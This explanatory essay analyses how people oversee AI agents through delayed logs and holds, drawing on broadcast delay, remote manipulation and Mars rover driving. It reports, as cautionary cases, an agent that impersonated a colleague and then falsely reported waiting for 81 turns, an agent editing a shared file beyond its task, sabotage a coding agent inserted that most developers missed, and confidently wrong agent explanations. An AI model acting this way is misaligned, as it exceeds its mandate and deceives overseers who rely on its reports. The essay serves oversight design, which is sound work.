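# Reviewing an AI agent's recent actions while it keeps working

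## What it means to review an agent through a delayed stream

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a command line or a mail account, to change things outside the conversation, and it uses the result of each change in its next step. The people responsible for an agent often see its actions late, while it is still working. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent at 10:00 to repair a web shop's failing tests and then goes to a meeting. At 10:04 the agent edits a configuration file that other services share, although the task did not require it. When the developer returns at 10:30, the agent is still working, and she has half an hour of commands, file changes and short comments to read.

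*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) treats an agent as a configured system of four elements: the model, the harness (the software that gives it tools, memory and permissions), the environment that its actions change, and the person or institution that delegates authority to it. In this case, the developer is the delegator. If the harness had blocked writes to shared files, the same model would not have changed this one.

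The monitoring stream is everything that reaches her about the agent's actions, outputs and surroundings, whether live or late. Here it is mostly a trace, the step-by-step record of actions, tool results and comments. The trajectory is the whole run since 10:00, judged together rather than step by step. Reading single steps in the trace can leave a very different impression from judging the trajectory. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) retells a run from a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. It then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply, and each of those reports looks harmless on its own in the trace.

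If the developer plays the record back from 10:00, usually faster than it happened, she is watching a replay, and nothing in it can change. If she starts the agent again from the code as it was at 10:00, she is doing a re-run. The agent might leave the configuration file alone this time, so a clean re-run would tell her little about what happened in the original run.

People use "delay" for two arrangements that protect the developer very differently. With a delayed view, she sees actions after they have taken effect. With a hold, each action waits in a buffer until a set time has passed or somebody has finished a check. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, a taxonomy of human involvement in AI systems, call review before release "synchronous with latency" because their test is whether a person can intervene before the output becomes effective, however long that takes.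 Suppose the edit at 10:04 had gone into a ten-minute hold. The hold would have expired at 10:14, while the developer was still in her meeting, and from then on she would have had only a delayed view. A hold that lasted until she approved the edit would have kept the file intact but made the agent wait. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes reducing that wait by using software to trace which planned actions depend on the held one, so that the agent can carry on with the rest.

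### Where the thirty minutes go

Oversight latency is the time between an action taking effect and somebody stopping the agent or correcting the action. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a control loop in which people monitor a system, assess the risk, decide and intervene. Timing that loop from when the action takes effect gives five parts: recording, queueing, noticing, deciding and stopping.

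In the scene, the agent makes the edit at 10:04, and the log records it almost at once. The entry goes unread for 26 minutes. At 10:30 the developer starts a replay at four times the original speed, and she reaches the edit a minute later. She takes two minutes to establish that the file was off limits, then tells the agent to stop. It halts a minute later, at 10:34. The latency is 0 + 26 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 30 minutes. A faster replay could have shortened it by one minute at most.

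Recording takes longer when the harness sends its log in batches, and some events are never recorded. Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, store a timestamped log of each session by default. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected such logs from 43 developers. The logs contain the user's messages, the agent's visible text, its tool calls and their results, but they include the agent's reasoning only in encrypted form. Wang and colleagues note that agent frameworks often keep no record of which outside effects an agent has already released, so a reviewer may have to learn from the recipient that a message was sent.

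Queueing is the time a finished record waits for a reader. The wait grows when the reader is in meetings or busy with other agents. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who regularly run several coding sessions at once, and eight said they usually ran three. These developers missed moments when an agent had stalled or needed their input. When an organisation reviews logs on a schedule, the wait depends on the time between reviews. With a weekly review, the record of an action waits three and a half days on average before anyone opens the file.

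Noticing an error is harder than reaching the right line, because an error can look ordinary long before it does visible damage. In 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, Wang and colleagues placed the median origin of the fault 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between origin and symptom at 67% of the run. In a thirty-minute run with evenly spaced steps, that means a mistake after about five minutes and a visible failure some twenty minutes later. The exact fractions deserve some caution because a language model annotated the runs, and in 37 of the 88 that also had human labels, it put the origin earlier than the step people had marked as decisive. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared in the trajectory before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. An experiment cited by Long and colleagues gives reason to doubt that a person reading along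 would have done better. Of more than 100 developers, 94% failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. When a monitor displayed a warning, 56% still accepted the malicious code.

Deciding takes time because an odd action may be legitimate. The developer has to know what the task allowed, what depends on the file and whether halting the agent now would do more harm than letting it finish. The agent's own comments are weak evidence on these points. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), one of the 17 developers interviewed estimated that 10% of explanations were wrong, all of them delivered with full confidence. Sharing responsibility can also slow the decision. Gaube and colleagues examined a hiring system with two designated overseers and found a risk that responsibility would diffuse between them.

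The time it takes to stop an agent runs from the user's instruction until the agent halts. Zhu and colleagues found that a message sent to a working Claude Code or Codex agent reaches the model only with the next tool result. Most tool calls return in under a second, but the 4% that last more than a minute account for 85% of the time spent in tools. Tools take about 60% of the time an agent spends on a request, so a message sent at a random moment while the agent is working has a roughly even chance of waiting behind a command that runs for more than a minute. Even after it arrives, the message may not correct the agent. Two of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed called mid-run correction inefficient and unreliable, and one of them described having to stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start over.

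### Exposure and catch-up time

While the latency runs, so does the agent. The number of further actions it takes, the exposure, is

N = r × L

where r is the agent's rate of action and L the oversight latency. At 6 actions a minute and 30 minutes' latency, 180 more actions run before the stop.

Six actions a minute is fast for a single coding agent. In TraceLab, the average request took 10.8 tool calls and 4.3 minutes, or about 2.5 calls a minute. At that rate, 30 minutes would produce 75 actions instead of 180. The agent that waited for Alex Turner took 98 actions in 22 minutes, about 4.5 a minute. But three agents working at TraceLab's average rate would together make 7.5 calls a minute, so 180 is a reasonable figure for a developer running the usual number of sessions.

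N counts actions that could cause damage, but most of them don't. Only two of the 98 actions in the Alex Turner run, renaming the account and sending the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent. At that rate, 180 actions would include about four lasting changes. One run isn't enough to establish the rate for agents in general, and the rate would be much higher for an agent that sends mail or moves money.

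A half-hour run is unusual. The median request in TraceLab took 38 seconds, and only one in a hundred took longer than 43.9 minutes. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) gathered almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers for *SWE-chat* and found that the 99.9th-percentile turn lasted almost an hour. Most requests end before a reviewer could fall far behind, so the lag begins to matter only in long unattended runs.

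A reviewer who decides to watch everything she missed faces a moving target. Let G be the gap, the minutes of missed activity, and s the speed of the replay. After T minutes she has watched sT minutes of the record. In the same time the record has grown from G to G + T. She reaches the present when the two are equal:

sT = G + T, so T = G/(s − 1)

A reviewer who is 30 minutes behind therefore needs 10 minutes to catch up at 4×, during which she watches 40 minutes of activity. At 2× she needs 30 minutes, and at normal speed she never catches up. The agent in the example takes another 60 actions during the 10-minute catch-up.

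She could also pause the agent first. The record then stops growing, the replay takes G/s, or 7.5 minutes, and the exposure during the replay is zero. Pausing saves her little time with one agent but much more with several, because k continuously active agents add k minutes of record every minute. If she has missed G minutes from each of them, catching up without pausing takes kG/(s − k). She never catches up if k is s or more, because the backlog stays constant when k equals s and grows when k is larger. The table gives the catch-up time after thirty missed minutes from each agent.

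| Agents working | Replay at 2× | Replay at 4× | Replay at 8× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 min | 10 min | about 4 min |
| 2 | never | 30 min | 10 min |
| 3 | never | 90 min | 18 min |
| 4 | never | never | 30 min |

With three agents and replay at 4× speed, she needs 90 minutes to catch up if they keep working, or 22.5 minutes if she pauses them.

Two facts about real agents shift this result in opposite directions. First, agents are seldom continuously active. Even with each pause capped at an hour, the average session in TraceLab spent 64% of its time waiting for the human, so three such sessions produce about as much record as one agent that never rests. Second, a replay speed of 4× is optimistic for text. Zhu and colleagues counted 186.9 million output tokens (words or pieces of words) over 2,783 hours of agent work, or about 19 tokens a second. Long and colleagues put the average adult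 reading speed at about 5.3. A reviewer who tried to read every token would thus move at roughly 0.3× and fall further behind as she read. Some of that output is reasoning she could not open (about two fifths of the output in Codex), but tool results add more text. To go through the whole output at 4×, she would have to skip about thirteen tokens in fourteen. In practice, replaying faster means leaving more out, which lowers her chance of noticing a problem.

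### Forms of human oversight

Current frameworks sort oversight by when the person acts. In the strictest form, a pre-action check, somebody approves each action before it runs. Baum and Laux compare this person to a gate, because the process produces no output without her contribution. They call somebody who watches live and can intervene a switch, because the process runs by default and she can divert it. They locate the border between the two on an older scale of automation, between the level where the computer acts if the human approves and the next, where it allows the human a limited time for a veto. On that scale the difference is one more step towards autonomy, but Baum and Laux consider it a change in kind, because the computer now acts if the human does nothing.

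Periodic review of logs, or after-the-fact review, comes later still and can only improve the system's future behavior. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed one case for three months. Eight university tutors read the logged chats between a statistics learning assistant and 159 students, and each commented on at least five conversations a week. By the time a tutor flagged a bad answer, the student had long since read it. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the comments first, and the team used them to update the assistant only once in that period. The tutors remained unsure whether their interventions mattered, which seems reasonable given a delay of weeks.

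Baum and Laux also describe anticipatory oversight, in which a person sets limits on what the system may do, inspects the results and revises the limits. Dhanorkar and colleagues found a good deal of this among the developers they interviewed, who wrote instruction files and deny lists, planned jointly with the agent and cut work into small pieces. These developers rarely watched an agent live and mostly reviewed the finished output. The researchers suspect this is because such small tasks leave little to watch. They held the interviews in mid-2025, mainly inside one large company, and relying on finished output may work less well for longer runs.

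Other authors classify oversight differently. *AI Agents Under EU Law* lists retrospective, real-time and continuous oversight. Gaube and colleagues separate layers of oversight by role: people who correct single outputs in real time, people who watch aggregate behaviour and redesign the system, and people who enforce rules and contracts.

The developer at 10:30 fits none of these categories neatly. She is reviewing the 10:04 edit after the fact, but she is also a live overseer of whatever the agent does at 10:35, and time spent on the review leaves less for the oversight. Schemes that classify one decision at a time don't cover this combination, though anyone who reads the trace of a running agent is ordinarily in this position.

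Researchers disagree over whether approving every action counts as oversight. Baum and Laux say approval alone does not, because a person who clicks "approve" as a matter of routine has become a component of the process. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, count approvals as oversight but report the same decline into routine approval, which they call "approval fatigue". Under either definition, a pre-action check reduces exposure to zero only if the person actually checks.

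### What a reviewer needs besides the stream

Seeing the stream more clearly does not by itself give a reviewer more control over the agent. Long and colleagues tested a dashboard that shows the state of several coding agents at a glance. Sixteen developers worked on matched tasks with and without it. With the dashboard, they completed tickets at a 63% higher rate and spent less effort on tracking, but neither their sense of control nor their reported success in redirecting the agents improved significantly. The tasks were short, and the measures of control were subjective.

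Gaube and colleagues argue that a reviewer also needs authority, meaning the access rights to halt or override the agent, and enough skill in the domain to choose the right intervention and carry it out. She must also be willing to act, have an accurate picture of the situation, and coordinate with others when several people share the task. Zhu and Cai therefore warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

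Skill may be the hardest of these to keep. The EU's AI Act calls for overseers of high-risk systems to watch for anomalies, stay alert to their own over-reliance on the machine, interpret its outputs and override them when necessary. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of agents erodes these abilities, because people who no longer do the work lose practice in judging it. Their position paper relies partly on self-reports for its evidence on agents, but automation researchers have long had the same worry. In the scene, this loss of skill would lengthen the gap between 10:31 and 10:33, or the reviewer would not react to the edit at all.

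The intervention also has to work at the moment she makes it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cautions that kill switches and rollbacks, which work for older kinds of software, might fail with agents. Some actions cannot be undone once they run. *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that retrospective review alone is not enough for emails to third parties, payments, changes to production databases and the release of code to live systems if their irreversibility leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If the agent had emailed the shop's customers at 10:04, the developer could have read about it at 10:30 and prevented a second mailing, but the customers would already have received the first.

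## Broadcast delay in live radio and television

A live radio broadcast, like that email, cannot be undone. Once listeners have heard a caller swear, the station can only apologise. Many stations therefore transmit live programmes a few seconds late and use the gap to cut what they don't want to air. This broadcast delay is a hold, because the caller's words cannot reach the audience until they leave the buffer.

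### From the tape machine to the dump button

Some early call-in shows kept callers' voices off the air. Halper (2017), in *The Early Years of Call-In Talk Radio*, describes *Party Line*, a show that began in Pittsburgh in 1951. Its two hosts repeated to listeners what each caller had told them. Another host, Joe Pyne, told an interviewer in 1952 that airing callers live would be too unpredictable and dangerous, but he was doing it by 1957.

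Tape delay gave hosts some protection against offensive remarks. In Radio World's *Talk Radio*, Ed Harvey recalls the system that engineers at the Philadelphia station WCAU built for his talk show around 1960. They added a second head to a tape recorder so that it played the conversation back for broadcast a few seconds after recording it. The tape ran at 7.5 inches a second, which gave Harvey 3.5 seconds to take in a remark, judge it and press a key labelled "Panic Button". The key cut off both the tape output and the telephone. Listeners heard a few seconds of silence while the offending words passed the playback head, and then the engineer restored the delay. After an incident on a Monday-night football programme, the engineers halved the tape speed, which doubled the delay to seven seconds. Harvey remembers the show as the first of its kind, though Halper's dates for Pyne make that doubtful.

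Digital memory has since replaced the tape, but the operator does much the same job. Eventide (2017) describes the procedure in the manual for its BD600+ delay unit. A buffer holds the programme before broadcast while an operator listens for obscene or libellous material. If she hears any, she presses a button marked "dump", which deletes a segment of the buffered sound.

Suppose a station uses an eight-second delay and has set the button to delete all eight seconds. A caller swears at 9:00:00, and listeners are due to hear it at 9:00:08. The operator presses the button at 9:00:03. The unit discards everything said since 8:59:55, none of which has aired, and jumps to the live conversation. Listeners may notice the jump, but there is no silence. But the buffer is now empty, so a second outburst would go straight to air.

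The unit rebuilds the delay by playing the programme slightly more slowly than it comes in. According to Eventide's *BD600+ Profanity Delay*, the factory setting restores a typical eight-second delay in 120 seconds, by spreading 112 seconds of talk over two minutes. Programmes with music or several speakers need longer. Meanwhile the unit can keep callers off the air until the delay reaches a "safe time", which the station chooses to suit the operator's reactions and the kind of speech she has to catch. With a safe time of four seconds, callers would be off the air for about a minute. The dump button normally lights up only when the delay exceeds the safe time, so the operator can see whether she is protected.

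A larger buffer avoids the unprotected minute. Eventide's *BD600 Broadcast Delay*, the product page for a closely related model, lists settings from 4 to 80 seconds. An eight-second dump from a full 80-second buffer leaves 72 seconds. But a longer delay takes longer to build, and longer to exit at a break or at the end of a show. At the factory rate, 80 seconds would take 20 minutes to build.

The programme goes out unless the operator acts. Baum and Laux would call her a switch, since her silence counts as consent. The BD600+ has the same default in its hardware. If it loses power, a relay connects the input directly to the output, and the station keeps broadcasting with no delay. That seems sensible for a radio station, where a power fault would otherwise mean certain silence and swearing is only a possibility. The same default would be much harder to defend for an agent that can make payments.

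### Five minutes for the Grammys

In February 2004, Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast during the Super Bowl half-time show on the American network CBS. CBS was due to broadcast the Grammy Awards a week later, and the Los Angeles Times' *Super Bowl Fallout Still Shaking Things Up* reported that the network would extend its usual five-second delay to five minutes. A spokesman said CBS wanted to make sure nothing similar happened again. After the ceremony, an Associated Press report in the Sun Journal (2004) confirmed that CBS had used the five-minute delay.

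A five-second delay gives an operator time to suppress a word or cut away from a picture. With five minutes, a production team can also remove part of the video and stretch the rest to fit, or lengthen the next break, as TV Technology's *Grammy Get Flash-Proofed* explains. The cable channel TNT chose a delay of only seven seconds for a basketball game that month.

### Why the delay costs so little

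The performers at the Grammys kept their normal pace, and the broadcast ran five minutes behind them throughout. If a programme lasts P minutes and the delay is D minutes, the audience reaches the end P + D minutes from the start of the show, however many songs or speeches it contains. On a three-hour show, a five-minute delay adds less than 3% and a seven-second delay adds less than 0.1%.

The delay works because nothing on stage depends on what the audience has already received. A radio host and a caller respond to each other live, before the sound enters the buffer, so the host can start his next sentence without knowing whether listeners have heard the last one. For the same reason, a dump rarely disrupts the show. Listeners lose a few seconds while the host and the caller keep talking.

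The operator can also keep up easily. Speech arrives no faster than she can listen to it, so no backlog forms, and she needs only enough delay to recognise a problem and press the button.

### When the operator misses the word

A longer delay gives an operator more time to decide what to cut, but it helps only if she notices the problem. On 22 February 2026, the BBC broadcast the BAFTA Film Awards after a delay that let its producers edit three hours of material into a two-hour programme. Nearly 15 minutes in, the broadcast included a racial slur that John Davidson, a campaigner who has Tourette syndrome, had shouted involuntarily while two actors were presenting an award. The producers, who were working in a truck, said they had not heard it, according to The Irish Times' *Bafta N-word controversy* (2026).

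The BBC's complaints unit later concluded that the broadcaster had unintentionally breached its standards, as RTÉ's *BBC breached editorial standards with BAFTA slur broadcast* (2026) reported. In its published finding, the BBC (2026) said it believed the producers because the word was very indistinct and because the same team recognised another slur about ten minutes later and cut it at once. So the hold, the editing equipment and the rules on offensive language all worked when somebody recognised a slur.

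Review after the broadcast then failed. Shortly after the first award went out, the team learned what Davidson had shouted but was unsure whether viewers could make it out on the recording. Nobody decided to take the programme off iPlayer, the BBC's streaming service, until about 9:30 the next morning. By then the incident was in the news, and anyone who opened the recording knew what to listen for. The complaints unit called the wait a serious mistake. In terms of oversight latency, most of the delay came from deciding, which took all night, rather than from noticing. The BBC has since begun reviewing how its teams monitor both the output and social media during major live events, which would give it a better chance of catching what gets through a hold.

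### Live streaming without a hold

Live-streaming services usually send video to viewers without an operator in between. In March 2019, a gunman used Facebook Live to stream part of his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. In the company's first account, *Update on New Zealand*, Sonderby (2019) reported that the video had fewer than 200 views while it was live and about 4,000 before Facebook removed it. The first user report arrived 12 minutes after the 17-minute broadcast ended. Business Insider noted that the reporter Jared Holt challenged this account, saying he had reported the stream during the attack. Even if he did, some people saw the video before any moderator stepped in.

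A few days later, Rosen, then a vice-president at Facebook, explained the slow response in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*. Facebook's automatic detection missed the video because it had too few examples of this kind to learn from. A more sensitive detector might also have flagged thousands of video-game streams, making the real attack hard to find among them. Facebook prioritised user reports about live videos, but once a stream had ended, it prioritised a report only if the user had reported the video for suicide. The first report on this video gave another reason, so Facebook did not prioritise it. Facebook removed the original within minutes of hearing from the police, but by then at least one user had posted a link to a copy elsewhere.

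In the first 24 hours Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies of the video. It blocked more than 1.2 million of them at upload and took down some 300,000 after people had posted them. Blocking at upload is a pre-action check, in which a program compares each new video with a digital fingerprint of a known one before anyone can watch it. The check could not work until somebody had identified the original. Even then, users kept altering the video, and Facebook eventually found more than 800 visually distinct versions. The check appears to have stopped about four in five copies, but the figures exclude any that Facebook failed to find.

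Rosen also gave two reasons why Facebook would not add a broadcast-style delay. The first was that users started millions of live broadcasts a day, too many for its roughly 15,000 content reviewers to check. Even two million broadcasts would have meant more than 130 a day for each reviewer, on top of everything else they had to check. The second was that Facebook relied on viewers to report dangerous videos, and a delay would have meant that viewers reported them later and emergency services were alerted later.

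The second argument is sound as long as the audience does the reviewing. A radio operator can act before the audience hears anything because she listens at the input to the buffer. If nobody had been watching the input, a delay would only have made the first report on the Christchurch stream come later. The argument doesn't rule out delaying a smaller group of streams while paid reviewers watch the input, though Facebook would first have had to pick the right streams.

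On a talk show, the offensive words are the harm to prevent, and deleting them from the buffer keeps them from the audience. The Christchurch video showed harm happening elsewhere, which delaying the video could not have stopped. A delay could have protected viewers from the images, but the people under attack needed someone to see those images as early as possible.

### What changes when the source is an agent

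Much of what an agent produces is more like the events in that video than the video itself. If the developer who was away at 10:04 had been watching the agent on an eight-second delay with a dump button, she could have deleted the configuration edit from her feed, but the shared file would still have changed. To protect the file, the buffer has to sit between the agent and the file, as the radio buffer sits between the studio and the transmitter.

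A buffer in that position slows the agent down, whereas a broadcast delay doesn't slow a radio host. A coding agent runs a test because it needs the result to choose its next edit. If the command is held for eight seconds, the agent has to wait, and it waits again at the next command whose result it needs, much like the operator of a distant machine. The harness could avoid the wait by reporting that the command had succeeded, but the agent would then be planning around something that hadn't happened.

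Discarding a held action can also cause later actions to fail. Suppose an agent issues a command to create a database table, followed by twenty commands that write to it. If the reviewer discards the first command and lets the others through, they will fail. She would have to discard all twenty as well and tell the agent that the table doesn't exist, so that it can plan again. A radio operator doesn't have to do this after a dump. And if the first command has already run, deleting it from the record leaves the table in place. Somebody then has to remove the table, if that can be done without damaging anything else.

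It is also harder to choose how long to hold an agent's actions. A listener can usually recognise a swearword within seconds, but an agent's mistake may show no symptoms for much of a run, and a fixed hold that waited for them would have to last that long. A reviewer could sometimes spot the mistake before symptoms appear, but a coding agent writes faster than she can read. She also relies on a record written partly by the agent, whereas a radio operator hears the caller directly.

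The broadcast method does suit some of an agent's outputs, such as messages that don't need a reply before the agent continues. If an agent has to send fifty separate invitations and then tidy a spreadsheet, the harness can hold each invitation for ten minutes while the agent carries on. A reviewer can discard one without affecting the other forty-nine, and the whole batch arrives ten minutes late. If the agent had to choose each guest based on the previous guest's reply, the same hold would add more than eight hours.

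## Operating remote machines through a time delay

In *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay* (1970), James Black, a master's student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had three subjects steer a mechanical arm using a television picture delayed by 3.5 seconds. He created the delay by running one tape through two video recorders, with 26 inches of tape between them, so that the second played back what the first had recorded. The subjects took about ten times as long as they did with a live picture. A tape delay of the same length had not slowed Ed Harvey's radio show, but it slowed Black's subjects because they needed the picture to decide what to do next.

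### Move and wait

Black was testing a result that William Ferrell had obtained at MIT for his doctoral thesis, *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (1964). Ferrell had operators grasp a small block with what he called a "minimal manipulator", a simple arm that moved in two directions and could close its jaws. They could see the arm clearly but not the control in their hands. He tested them with no delay and with delays of 1.0, 2.1 and 3.2 seconds.

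An operator who steers continuously by a delayed picture soon makes mistakes. Suppose he pushes the arm to the right until the screen shows it at the block. With a delay of 3.2 seconds, the arm reached the block 3.2 seconds ago and has since gone past it. If he now pulls back until the picture looks right, he overshoots in the other direction. Ferrell's operators avoided this by making a short move without feedback (an "open-loop" move), then stopping and waiting for the picture to show the result before moving again. Ferrell and his thesis supervisor, Thomas Sheridan, reported in IEEE Spectrum (1967) that this move-and-wait strategy kept accuracy high, but that completion time rose roughly linearly with the delay.

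People seem to adopt the strategy without instruction. In the telesurgery experiments in *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, subjects steered a robot arm along a path with delays of up to 2.5 seconds. They began to move and pause in the early trials, and the researchers had to impose a pace and a time limit to stop them from pausing.

Ferrell's operators were so consistent that he could predict the time for a delayed task from their performance without a delay. In simplified form, the prediction is

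T = T₀ + n(d + r)

where T₀ is the completion time without a delay, n the number of open-loop moves the task requires, d the delay and r a short reaction time, for which Ferrell allowed 0.2 seconds. A task that takes five seconds and six moves without a delay would take 5 + 6 × 3.4, or about 25 seconds, with a delay of 3.2 seconds.

Ferrell found that the number of waits rose linearly with the task's index of difficulty, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the distance to move to the permitted final error. Halving the permitted error therefore adds about the same number of waits each time.

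Black tested whether this held for an arm that could move and turn in every direction, as a human arm can. His subjects stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and fitted a plate with a hole over an upright peg. Completion time again rose linearly with the number of waits. The delay affected final positioning most. Without a delay, it made little difference whether the hole in the plate was 1 inch or 0.625 inches wide. With the delay, subjects took significantly longer with the smaller hole, probably because they could no longer jiggle the plate and watch until it lined up. The experiment had only three subjects, and the tenfold slowdown applies only to these tasks and this delay, but the linear relationship agrees with Ferrell's.

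### The same sum for an agent

An agent whose harness holds its actions waits much as Ferrell's operators did. If the agent needs the result of each action before taking the next, holding n actions for h seconds each makes the run n × h seconds longer. With 500 such actions, a 10-second hold adds 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes.

The hold lengthens a faster agent's run by a larger percentage. At TraceLab's average of 2.5 tool calls a minute, 500 calls take 200 minutes without the hold, which makes the run 42% longer. An agent making six calls a minute would need only 83 minutes, so the hold doubles its time.

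Waits add up only when they follow one another. The table shows what happens to the 83 minutes when the developer groups the steps, splits the work or holds fewer actions.

| Arrangement of 500 steps, 10-second hold | Waits in sequence | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| Hold every step, all in one sequence | 500 | 83 min 20 s |
| Five independent sequences of 100 steps, side by side | 100 | 16 min 40 s |
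| One hold for each batch of ten steps | 50 | 8 min 20 s |
| Hold only one step in twenty | 25 | 4 min 10 s |

Batching requires the agent to choose all ten steps before it has seen any of their results. It can do that when it renames a variable in ten files, but rarely when it is looking for the cause of a bug. Batching also saves time only if the wait is fixed, as with a timer. If a reviewer needs the ten seconds to read each action, a batch of ten takes her 100 seconds, the same as reviewing the actions one at a time.

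Parallel work is also limited by the reviewer's time. Five actions can wait on five timers at once, but a single reviewer still reads them one at a time, so 500 actions at ten seconds each take her 83 minutes.

Holding one step in twenty reduces the reviewer's work to about four minutes of reading. But somebody has to decide in advance which steps to hold, or leave that decision to an automated check, as some coding agents do. If a harmful action is among the other nineteen, the reviewer sees it only after a delay.

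### Supervisory control

Ferrell and Sheridan thought move-and-wait might be tolerable on the Moon, where the loop delay averages 2.6 seconds. For Mars they gave a minimum delay of 188 seconds, which they called excessive. That figure is about the one-way travel time of a radio signal when Mars is nearest, so the true minimum for the loop is about twice as long. Since nobody can shorten the delay, they proposed reducing the number of moves that depend on it.

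They wanted to put a computer next to the remote arm to handle the fast corrections, an arrangement they called supervisory control. They described it as three loops. In the remote loop, the distant computer reads the arm's sensors and adjusts its movements towards a short-range goal, without waiting for instructions from Earth. In the supervisory loop, the operator occasionally sets a new goal, changes the machine's settings or takes over directly. In the local loop, the operator tries out commands on a model of the remote system in his own computer on Earth. With this arrangement, he might send a single command to get a block instead of sending a dozen small movements and waiting after each.

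The supervisor also has to divide the task sensibly. Ferrell and Sheridan described a computer that had to move one block past another on a ten-by-ten grid. To plan the whole job at once, the computer had to consider two million combinations of positions. If the operator first told it to move the second block out of the way, it had two problems of 20,000 combinations each.

The operator had to set limits as well. In Mantran, a programming language from the MIT laboratory, the basic command moved the arm in a given direction until a sensor registered a certain state, such as contact, or the arm had gone a set distance. The operator therefore had to decide, before the arm moved, what would stop it. *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, Sheridan's later review of research needs for space, includes constraints and contingencies, along with goals, in what a supervisor passes to the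 machine.

Hill and Bliss, at the Stanford Research Institute, found an advantage for this form of control both with a three-second delay and with no delay. The advantage depends on the machine being reliable, however. In a simulation by S. G. McCandlish at MIT, operators could hand parts of a block-moving task to automatic routines, and the screen went blank while a routine ran. When the routines had bugs, operators often called the picture back just to check that the system was still working, which used up some of the attention they had saved.

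An AI agent already has the equivalent of the remote loop, since it runs a test, reads the error and tries again without asking anybody. Holding every step for review puts the reviewer's delay back into that loop. Under supervisory control, the reviewer would set the goal and the limits and let the loop run, which is close to the anticipatory oversight that Baum and Laux describe.

### Predictive displays

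A predictive display also reduces waiting, by showing the operator where the arm will be. A computer draws a model of the arm over the delayed video, and the model responds to the controls at once. *Predictive Display For Teleoperation With Delay*, a short NASA description of one such system, describes the model as a "phantom" robot whose movements the real image follows after the delay. Sheridan (1984) explained that the model and the video coincide if the operator stops for one round-trip delay.

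The operator can then make longer moves before stopping to check. Sheridan reported that with delays of one to three seconds, the technique reduced completion times by 50 to 150%. Completion time can't fall by more than 100%, so he presumably meant that tasks took that much longer without the display. In that case the display saved between a third and three fifths of the time.

But the phantom shows only what the computer expects the arm to do. If the operator closes the jaws on a block and the block slips out, the phantom still carries its block towards the destination, and he keeps steering by the phantom until the video shows that the jaws are empty. By then he has spent the whole delay moving empty jaws, and he may have knocked something else over.

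Contact with objects is a likely source of such errors. Sheridan listed grasping among the unsolved problems in simulating a remote arm. Black warned that an operator could accidentally force the remote arm against an immovable object and waste several move-and-wait cycles before noticing. A phantom arm would pass through the object if the model didn't include it.

Similarly, an agent could predict the result of a command waiting in a hold and plan its next steps from that prediction. If each prediction independently has a 95% chance of being right, ten in a row will all be right only about 60% of the time. When a prediction is wrong, the agent has to discard every step that relied on it, which is easy only while those steps are also waiting in the buffer.

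### Driving on Mars

Operators have to use supervisory control for every drive on Mars. On 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove 246 metres in two and a half hours. Radio signals were taking about 20 minutes to cross the 362 million kilometres from Earth. If someone had steered the rover in ten-metre moves and waited 40 minutes for the result of each, the waiting alone would have taken almost 17 hours.

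The Perseverance rover's drivers plan a complete drive and send it all at once. *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), published by the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs the rover for NASA, describes the procedure. The drivers study the terrain and the rover's latest status data, then sketch a route as waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. The rover carries out the plan after receiving it.

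Between waypoints, the rover's AutoNav system steers around obstacles. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* notes that AutoNav sees only from the rover's position and can't plan far ahead. The drivers see the results later. A driver who had watched the pictures arrive on 10 December could still have done little, because a picture and a stop command together take 40 minutes to travel between the planets. At that day's average speed, a rover covers about 65 metres in that time.

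JPL had Anthropic's Claude models set the waypoints for that drive and for another of 210 metres two days earlier. The models used orbital images and slope data to identify features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and to produce a continuous route. According to Anthropic, Claude built the route from ten-metre segments, then criticised and revised its draft.

Before sending the commands to Mars, the engineers ran them through a virtual replica of the rover, which JPL calls a digital twin, and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables. JPL says this was to make sure the commands were fully compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic adds that the simulation projected the rover's positions and checked for hazards along the way.

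The two accounts differ on how much people contributed. JPL describes a route created without the input of human route planners. Anthropic, which had more reason to emphasize Claude's part, reports that JPL's engineers reviewed the plans and made minor changes. Before the drive, ground-level images that Claude had not seen gave the drivers a clearer view of sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor, so they divided the route more finely there. Both drives succeeded, but two are too few to show how often an AI-planned route would fail.

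The engineers checked a plan before the rover acted, and the rover then carried out all the steps without further approval. A review of an hour or a day therefore delays a drive only once, however many steps the plan has. This approach works well on Mars partly because the ground hardly changes between the review and the drive. An AI agent often works on files that other people are changing, so a plan approved at 10:00 may no longer be safe at 10:20.

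When the engineers let the rover drive alone, they also give up the chance to correct it on the way. Before it sets off, its instructions or software must already cover anything that should make it stop. Mistakes can be permanent. In 2009 an earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap and never got out.

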